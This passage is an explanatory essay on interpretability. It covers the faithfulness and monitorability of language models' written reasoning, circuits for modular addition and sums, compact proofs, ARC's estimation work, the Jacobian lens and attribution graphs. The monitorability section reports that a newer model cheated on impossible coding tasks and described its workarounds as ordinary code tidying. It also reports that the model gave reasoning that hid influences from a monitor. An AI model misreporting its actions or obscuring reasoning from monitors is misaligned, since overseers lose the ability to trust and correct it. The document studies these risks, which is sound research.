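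Written exchanges between models can contribute just as little to the answer. Richardson and colleagues cite studies of debates in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With the same amount of computation, a debate does not reliably beat a single model that answers several times and takes the most common answer. When the debaters are similar, each round leaves their expected belief unchanged, so the arguments add little to a vote. Richardson and colleagues conclude that written reasoning cannot by itself show strong equivalence, and that its faithfulness will depend largely on how developers train the model.

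### Tasks that need written steps

The main reply to these doubts is that on hard enough tasks a model has no choice but to use its text. Because each layer of a transformer uses only what the layers below it have produced, no chain of dependent steps in a model with L layers can be longer than L layers unless it passes through a token that the model has written. A written token carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, where the next chain can start from it. With m written tokens, the longest possible chain is

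(m + 1) × L

In a model with 60 layers, the longest chain of sequential steps is 60 without any writing and 30,060 after 500 tokens. Filler dots don't lengthen the chain, because they are the same whatever the model has worked out and so can't pass a result to later steps. They only let the model do more work in parallel, which helps with searching a list for three numbers but not with a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

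If a task takes more dependent steps than a model's layers allow, the model has to write down some of the intermediate results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with hints that took some reasoning to use. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed the model working it out.

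The two results are compatible in much the same way as the psychologists' results. Text is a good record of long calculations, because the model needs somewhere to store partial results, but a poor record of influences that act in one step. Even for long calculations, the argument requires only that the text contain the partial results, which a person may not be able to read.

In 2025 researchers argued over whether reasoning models could handle long calculations. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave them puzzles of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero and the models began to write less as the puzzles grew. Critics replied that 15 discs require 32,767 moves, more than a model could reasonably print, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution,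 and that models could write a short program to solve the Hanoi puzzle when asked. The claim of a general limit is now out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the "complete accuracy collapse" in Apple's study with the gold-medal scores that reasoning models soon reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and with the famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. These successes show what the models can do, but not whether their written reasoning accurately describes how they do it.

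### Newer models write less down

OpenAI runs a much broader version of the hint test on its current models. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and answers a question about what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of question. The first is whether a change to the task, such as an added hint, affected the answer. The second is which steps the model took on a mathematical problem with only a few possible solutions. The third requires the monitor to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything.

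The score comes from Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same answer. A monitor that always answers "yes, the hint mattered" catches every case where the hint mattered but clears none of the others, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and being right 90% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.81.

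Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better the more the model had written, so the text contains information about what the model did. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less. Astra's reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. The two models were closer when both wrote at length.

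On two of the tests, one of which used health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to read even when its reasoning was long. Changing the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Turpin and colleagues had found the same thing in GPT-3.5. On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reader who checked only the reasoning would have missed those mentions.

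On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

The monitor was itself GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model may find its own style of reasoning easier to interpret than another's. This could explain some of the gap, but it would not explain the empty reasoning.

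The UK's AI Security Institute measured more directly how much Astra can do without writing. It gave the model problems from mathematics competitions and required an immediate answer. It used the results to estimate a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. According to the system card, the time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol. A person can generally follow Astra's writing, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear.

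Anthropic has reported a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This presumably also applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

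This trend weakens the reply about hard tasks. The limit on chains of dependent steps still holds, but a model needs to write less if it learns to do more within its layers, or to do steps in parallel that a person would do in order. METR's result still applies to hints too complicated for a model to use without writing, but fewer hints are that complicated for Astra than for the models of 2025.

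The trend doesn't seem to be limited to two products. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined which stages of development are responsible for it. Models reason better without writing when the underlying network is better at predicting text, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Developers try to improve text prediction for its own sake, so they get more unwritten reasoning whether or not they want it. Pachocki and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring models through their written reasoning to become harder as the models become more intelligent.

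OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that the results make it more important to develop ways to audit models without relying on the text. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has responded by moving part of its effort to methods that read a model's activations directly, to catch reasoning the model never writes down.

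## Small networks worked out in full

Researchers have the best chance of working out a network's method from its internals when the network is tiny and does one task that mathematicians already understand. In a few such cases, they have recovered the procedure from input to answer and checked it by replacing parts of the network with formulas. The task they have studied most is modular addition, in which the count returns to zero each time it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2.

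### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

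The network had learned to place numbers around a circle and to add them by adding their angles. On a clock face each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

The network doesn't store an angle as such. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

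cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 9, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1. For 5, they are −0.866 and 0.5. The identities give

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

and these are the coordinates of the point at 60°. The network then gives each candidate answer c a logit that depends on how close c is to that point. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°, then

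logit(c) = cos(w × (a + b − c))

The network outputs 2 because its logit, cos 0° = 1, is the highest. The neighbours 1 and 3 have logits of 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, has a logit of −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the closest wrong answers score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. On circle k, each number is k × 3.2° further round than the one before, and the network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high is next to the correct one on circle 14, where it scores 0.998, but almost opposite it on circle 35, where it scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals 1.4.

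To test whether the network uses the sines and cosines found inside it, the team intervened on the network and measured the effects on its loss (its error). In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five circles from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

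The MLP passes its results on through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73). This suggests that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out are mostly noise.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to follow the network through training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its results on both the training pairs and the other pairs hardly changed. Over the same period, deleting the five circles from the logits hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, so the network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the circles. Its accuracy on the other pairs jumped only later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

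### Adding by averaging

Soon afterwards, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different method in a very similar network. They named the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Working modulo 59, they found that a standard one-layer transformer used the Clock, while one whose attention was fixed to draw equally on both numbers used the Pizza.

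The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. On the clock face, 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.866, 0.5), so their midpoint is (−0.433, −0.25). This is halfway out from the centre in the direction 210°, which is half the sum of the two angles (270° + 150° = 420°). For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction, 30°. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 30° and 210°, and each other sum has its own line. The network gives the sum whose line is nearest to the midpoint. The areas nearest to each line form a pair of opposite slices, like those of a pizza.

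The two methods give these logits:

Clock: logit(c) = cos(w × (a + b − c))

Pizza: logit(c) = |cos(w × (a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w × (a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 9 and 5 it is |cos 60°| = 0.5, so the right answer gets 0.5 instead of 1. For 9 and 3, which are opposite, the midpoint is the centre and every answer gets zero. When the modulus is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

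The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily. The MLP's neurons replace negative numbers with zero, so adding the output for x to the output for −x gives |x|. This would explain why the network with fixed attention learned the Pizza.

Both networks add correctly, so accuracy can't tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that can:

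- **Distance irrelevance** is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. In the Pizza this logit depends heavily on the difference, so pairs that share a difference have similar logits and the measure is low. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.
- **Gradient symmetricity** is how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The Pizza just averages the two vectors, so the responses should match. The similarity was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network.

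The team also deleted circles. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers with certain differences. With three circles it got 91.4%, whereas the Clock network got 100%.

A tester could compute distance irrelevance from the logits alone, without examining the network's internals. Like the response times that Pylyshyn recommended to psychologists, it shows that outputs can reveal more about a method than whether its answers are right. But it requires the logits for every pair, which a user who sees only the chosen answer doesn't have.

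When the team gradually changed the attention from fixed to fully learned, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly. Some networks in between appeared to use both methods, Pizza on some circles and Clock on others. Many networks used neither method. By the team's strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task placed the numbers on circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later work to analyze in detail.

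### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one split a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, one can work out 9 + 5 modulo 12 from remainders on division by 3 and by 4. When divided by 3, the numbers 9 and 5 leave remainders of 0 and 2, so the answer must leave 2, which means it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. When divided by 4, they each leave 1, so the answer must again leave 2, which means it is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12.

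A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do an approximate version of it. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Each circle arranges the numbers differently, so only the right answer is in the favoured group on all of them. Modulo 113, the answer that was 8 too high was close to the right answer on circle 14 but far from it on circle 35.

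McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer of nearly all of them, including Clock networks, the input to each neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Across a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves without lowering accuracy. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use circles that match its factors. The researchers consider this strong evidence for their account.

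In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values entering the neurons of the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had already added the angles, those values would trace a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and looked almost identical to those of the Pizza network. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

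That conclusion seems too strong. Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the values leaving the neurons, whereas the follow-up analyses the values entering them. Both findings can be right if the neurons, rather than the attention, do most of the multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that neither of the 2023 measures always separates networks with learned attention from those with fixed attention. But in their data the two groups differ substantially in gradient symmetricity, so the attention evidently changes something.

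Researchers still use the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained by different learning rules to add modulo 31, and reports a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 in every one, well inside the Clock's range. It also warns against identifying an algorithm by how well its formula fits, because terms based on the Clock formula explain 81% of the variation in artificial Pizza logits, and the figure is the same with the two swapped. A high distance irrelevance doesn't establish how a network computes its answer either. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found it in networks that keep the coordinates of the two numbers side by side instead of adding them, and the inputs to the neurons of those networks form neither a circle nor a disc.

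Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. They give the same answers, and both narrow the answer down on several circles, but they use different formulas for the logits. In a still more detailed description, even two Clock networks usually differ because they use different circles, though few people would call that a difference of algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of circles to the random weights a network starts with.

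McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of links, which programmers can write with different data structures without changing the method. They place the algorithm at the top of Marr's three levels, which describes what a system computes. That seems to be a mistake, because these networks compute modular addition, and a table of 3,481 stored answers would compute the same thing modulo 59. Narrowing down the answer on circles is one way of computing it, so the algorithm belongs on the middle level with other procedures.

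Pylyshyn would probably not have called the Clock and the Pizza strongly equivalent, since the Clock relies on multiplication and the Pizza on absolute values. For many purposes that standard is too strict, and it makes sense to use the least detailed description that still predicts what one wants to know. The difference doesn't matter for predicting how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus. It does matter for shrinking the network by deleting circles, because the Pizza will start to fail on numbers that are nearly opposite and the Clock won't.

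A description can also be so abstract that it rules out very little. McCracken and colleagues prove that the neurons in their networks respond only to groups of nearby answers, but they acknowledge that any neuron following a wave would satisfy the theorem. Their case therefore rests mainly on measurements showing that the neurons do follow waves. It would have been seriously weakened if the neurons had stored individual sums instead.

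*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a more general approach. It defines what it means for two models to share an interpretation and gives a procedure for testing whether they do, without interpreting either model first. If such tests prove reliable, researchers could work out how one network solves a problem and then check which others the same explanation applies to.

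### Shorter proofs

Some researchers judge explanations by their use, because people can disagree indefinitely about whether an explanation is deep enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy and all worked in much the same way. In each, a single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. Given 50 and 52, it attends to 52 about twelve times as strongly (3.4² ≈ 12), so 52 dominates the output.

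The simplest proof uses none of this and runs the network on every possible input. That is feasible with 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences, but each additional number in the sequence would multiply the work by at least 64. A shorter proof uses the fact that the output combines separate contributions from the attention pattern, the copying, and a direct path around both, so it needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It assumes the worst-case order for those numbers. The shortest proofs also use the details of how the attention grows and what the head copies.

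| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| use the separate parts | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| use the details of each part | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and ran each one on all 151 networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and usually guaranteed lower accuracy. The best compromise in the table uses about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower.

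The guarantees weaken because real networks don't follow the explanation exactly. Each part has small errors that look like noise and do almost no harm in practice. But a proof can't assume that these errors cancel out. Unless it establishes how they combine, it has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer at once. This problem grows with the number of parts, and Gross and colleagues regard it as a key obstacle to the whole approach.

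A mistaken explanation can make the guarantee too low to be useful, but not false, because the argument behind each proof holds for any weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. A more accurate explanation should give a higher guarantee, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

However, people normally measure accuracy on a sample of inputs rather than on every input. A random sample of 1,000 sequences would usually give the accuracy of one of these networks to within about 0.2 percentage points, with no knowledge of the mechanism. Only the proof offers certainty, but being certain of 70% accuracy is of little use to somebody who can be almost sure of 99.9% from a sample.

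### Competing with random samples

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, takes random sampling as the standard to beat. Its goal, as the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains, is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling would for the same amount of computation. For N random runs,

expected squared error = variance of the output ÷ N

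so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the runs.

Sampling is especially poor at measuring rare events. Suppose a model causes a disaster only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. But the estimate could be badly wrong if the assumed structure were wrong. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true risk would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

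The centre wants estimates derived from a network's structure rather than extrapolated from samples. Suppose a network takes strings of n bits, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 strings tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. The kind of estimator the centre has in mind would give 100 ÷ 2ⁿ, keeping the estimate of 0 for the other strings unless it were given an explanation of why they behave like the 100 tested.

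To rule out explanations that simply contain the average, the centre requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The matching sampling principle is the centre's name for the conjecture that adequate explanations always exist. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's research, the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value.

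These explanations needn't make sense to people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that many will be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read, and that only an algorithm will use them. Reading one wouldn't teach anyone how the network adds, as learning the Clock does. It would still help estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if no tester has ever seen it do so, which is the purpose *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes.

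The results so far concern much simpler objects. In 2025 the centre found a method that matches sampling, in theory and in practice, at estimating how much of a space lies on the chosen side of every boundary in a random set. The centre also extended the method to a few related problems, such as estimating the chance that a random set of logical conditions is satisfied.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a wide MLP with random weights without running the network, and does so more accurately than sampling. The paper compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step that remains to be worked out. Because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, the result is little evidence yet of whether the approach can capture a learned method such as the Clock.

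### From small networks to large ones

The work on modular addition shows that training can produce a procedure that people can write down, test and use to predict the effects of damaging the network. Unlike people studying a large language model, the researchers knew the mathematics of the task beforehand, could recognise a sine wave when they found one, and could run every possible input. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, that their measures of training progress apply only to small networks on this one task, and that larger models solve harder problems with more and larger circuits.

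The disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza also matters for large models. If networks trained on the same tiny task could learn unrelated methods, a large model might contain many methods for a single task, and explaining one would leave the others unexplained. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer their unified account partly to address this concern, but they note that it covers only modular addition.

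A large model may not use the method found in a small one. Answering "What month is six months after August?" requires addition modulo 12, which the Clock method would suit well. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions with the same base-ten mechanism it uses for ordinary sums.

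## Tracing the computation inside large language models

Researchers have fully explained the small networks that add on a circle, but nobody has done the same for a large language model. Researchers can trace parts of a large model's computation, usually for one prompt at a time.

This work has two separate aims, which are to find the intermediate results that a model stores (variable interpretability) and to find the steps that compute and combine them (algorithm interpretability). Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who worked out how a model does modular addition, uses this distinction to explain what a new method can be expected to reveal. For example, someone who opens a supermarket till halfway through a bill and finds a subtotal of 21 has found a variable, but still doesn't know whether the till adds in decimal or binary.

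### Reading intermediate results as words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding variables, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens takes an activation from the middle of a model and lists the words it tends to make the model write, either immediately or later in the text. The list can include concepts that the model never writes.

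The calculation starts from a small change to the vector at one layer and one position. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the vectors that come out of the last layer, at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each entry of a final vector changes with each entry of the earlier one. On a single prompt, these rates depend partly on what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. To keep only the general tendency, the researchers average the table over 1,000 prompts and over many pairs of positions:

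J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Suppose the vectors had only one entry each, and raising it by 0.01 raised the final entry by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The rates would be 3 and 1, so J would be 2. The lens multiplies an activation by J instead of running the remaining layers, then converts the result into words as the model itself does after its last layer:

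lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

The model's own table W gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J and applies W directly. It works well in the last layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model represents concepts differently.

The Jacobian lens shows a model's intermediate results in the middle layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, "spider" appears in those layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show only the next word.

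### Swapping the spider for an ant

A concept can be readable from a model's activations without affecting the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations directly. The lens gives each word a direction in the residual stream. They measured how far an activation extends along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts were 5 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they would become 0.5 and 5. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

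The same kind of swap worked on other unwritten concepts:

| Task | Concept in the lens | Replacement | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| write a line to rhyme with "night" | fight | light | "coming fight" became "morning light" |
| give the opposite of "small", in Chinese | big (in English) | long (in English) | the Chinese for "big" became the Chinese for "long" |

In the rhyming example, the swap changed a word that comes before the rhyming word. The model had evidently stored the end of the line in advance and chosen the earlier word to fit it.

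These are selected examples. Another test used 50 questions that each required one unwritten intermediate fact. Swapping that fact for a random one of the same type produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures could mean that the lens only roughly locates the concept, or that the model sometimes gets the answer another way.

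Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8", so that the intermediate swap just changes the answer directly. If that were the case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Nanda considered the related possibility that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, and get "Paris" without first working out "France". The difference in depth is evidence against this too. But when Nanda and two other researchers repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some of the prompts they examined, so some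 questions that seem to require two steps may take only one.

Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of steps in sequence. Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it did correctly without writing out any steps. They numbered the layers from 0 to 100. The first intermediate value, 21, reached the top of the lens's list around layer 71. The second, 42, reached it about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached it only in the final layers. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, showed that the same depths mattered to the answer.

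Psychologists wanted this sort of process tracing when they asked people to think aloud, but here the subject doesn't have to report anything. Such tracing is becoming more useful as models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The lens shows that the model computed 21, but it doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17.

### What the lens misses

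The words in the lens account for at most 10% of the variance in a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this part matters more than its size suggests. For 90 two-step questions, they found the intermediate concept's vector by a method other than the lens, then split it into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping the first part, which was about 10–15% of the vector's variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the lens's version of the concept fixed.

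The lens seems to find the part of the activations that matters most for these questions. Other tasks use information that the lens doesn't capture. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, even though "Spanish" had also appeared in the lens during that task.

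Line lengths gave a similar result. A model that continues a passage with regular line breaks must keep track of how long each line is, but no numbers appeared in the lens as it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. A model can therefore use the same fact through different internal processes depending on the task, so tracing how it answers questions about line length would reveal little about how it keeps its lines even.

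The standard lens is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss a concept that takes a phrase to express. Nanda expects some false positives too, because averaging over many prompts gives a crude estimate of how a model represents a concept. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading, since swapping one concept for another may remove only part of the first and add something unrelated. He considers the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them.

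Trying the lens takes few prompts. Nanda's group used 25 short ones instead of 1,000, and tests in the original study showed that ten work almost as well. The group also found something unexpected because Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". The phrases tended to appear where the type of text was unclear, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model became worse at identifying the type of text. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model may sometimes store a description of the step it is carrying out as well as the step's result.

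Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, aren't limited to one token at a time. One language model describes an activation in ordinary text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A close reconstruction suggests that the text captured much of the information in the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true. The second model might ignore a false detail or rely on wording that a person would read differently.

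### From a prompt to a graph

To find an algorithm, researchers need to know how one variable leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace these links in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with an arrow wherever one feature directly affects another or the output.

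The graph describes a stand-in for the model, because many of the model's own neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how the team built this replacement model. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing an activation it predicts what the MLPs will do with one. Each of its 30 million features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

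predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum of (activation × output vector) for all features at layers up to ℓ

The training favours using few features, so only about 235 are active on a typical token.

The predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run instead of explaining them. With these additions, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error nodes make up any difference.

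What remains is simple enough to trace. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of the arrows that reach it. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute least to the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then label the remaining features from texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

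The graph gives only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using an association between the two cities while also working out the answer in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer on almost every prompt they examined. There may therefore be no single method that a model uses, even for one question.

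The graphs and the Jacobian lens give consistent results where the two methods overlap. Using the graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found that the Haiku model stored possible rhymes before beginning a line in about half the poems they examined. The later study used the Jacobian lens and found the same kind of planning in a newer model.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition gives the clearest picture of an algorithm in a model of this kind, because the researchers could check how each feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes that run side by side:

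- **Size.** Some features respond to numbers near 36 and others to numbers near 60. Together they activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Other features respond to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. They activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

The two routes then combine to give the answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Neither route carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate of size already includes the units.

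The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. The network needs such features because of the way it computes. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs is high enough. If f(a, b) is the total input to a feature when the digits are a and b, and each digit contributes separately, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5, would therefore also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which does. The network avoids this by first recognising particular pairs of digits and then grouping the pairs that make 5.

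To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed parts of it. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and the 8 is what adding 9 and 9 would give. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. The researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits. The evidence is stronger for the more general result that damaging the last-digit route left the size route mostly intact, and vice versa.

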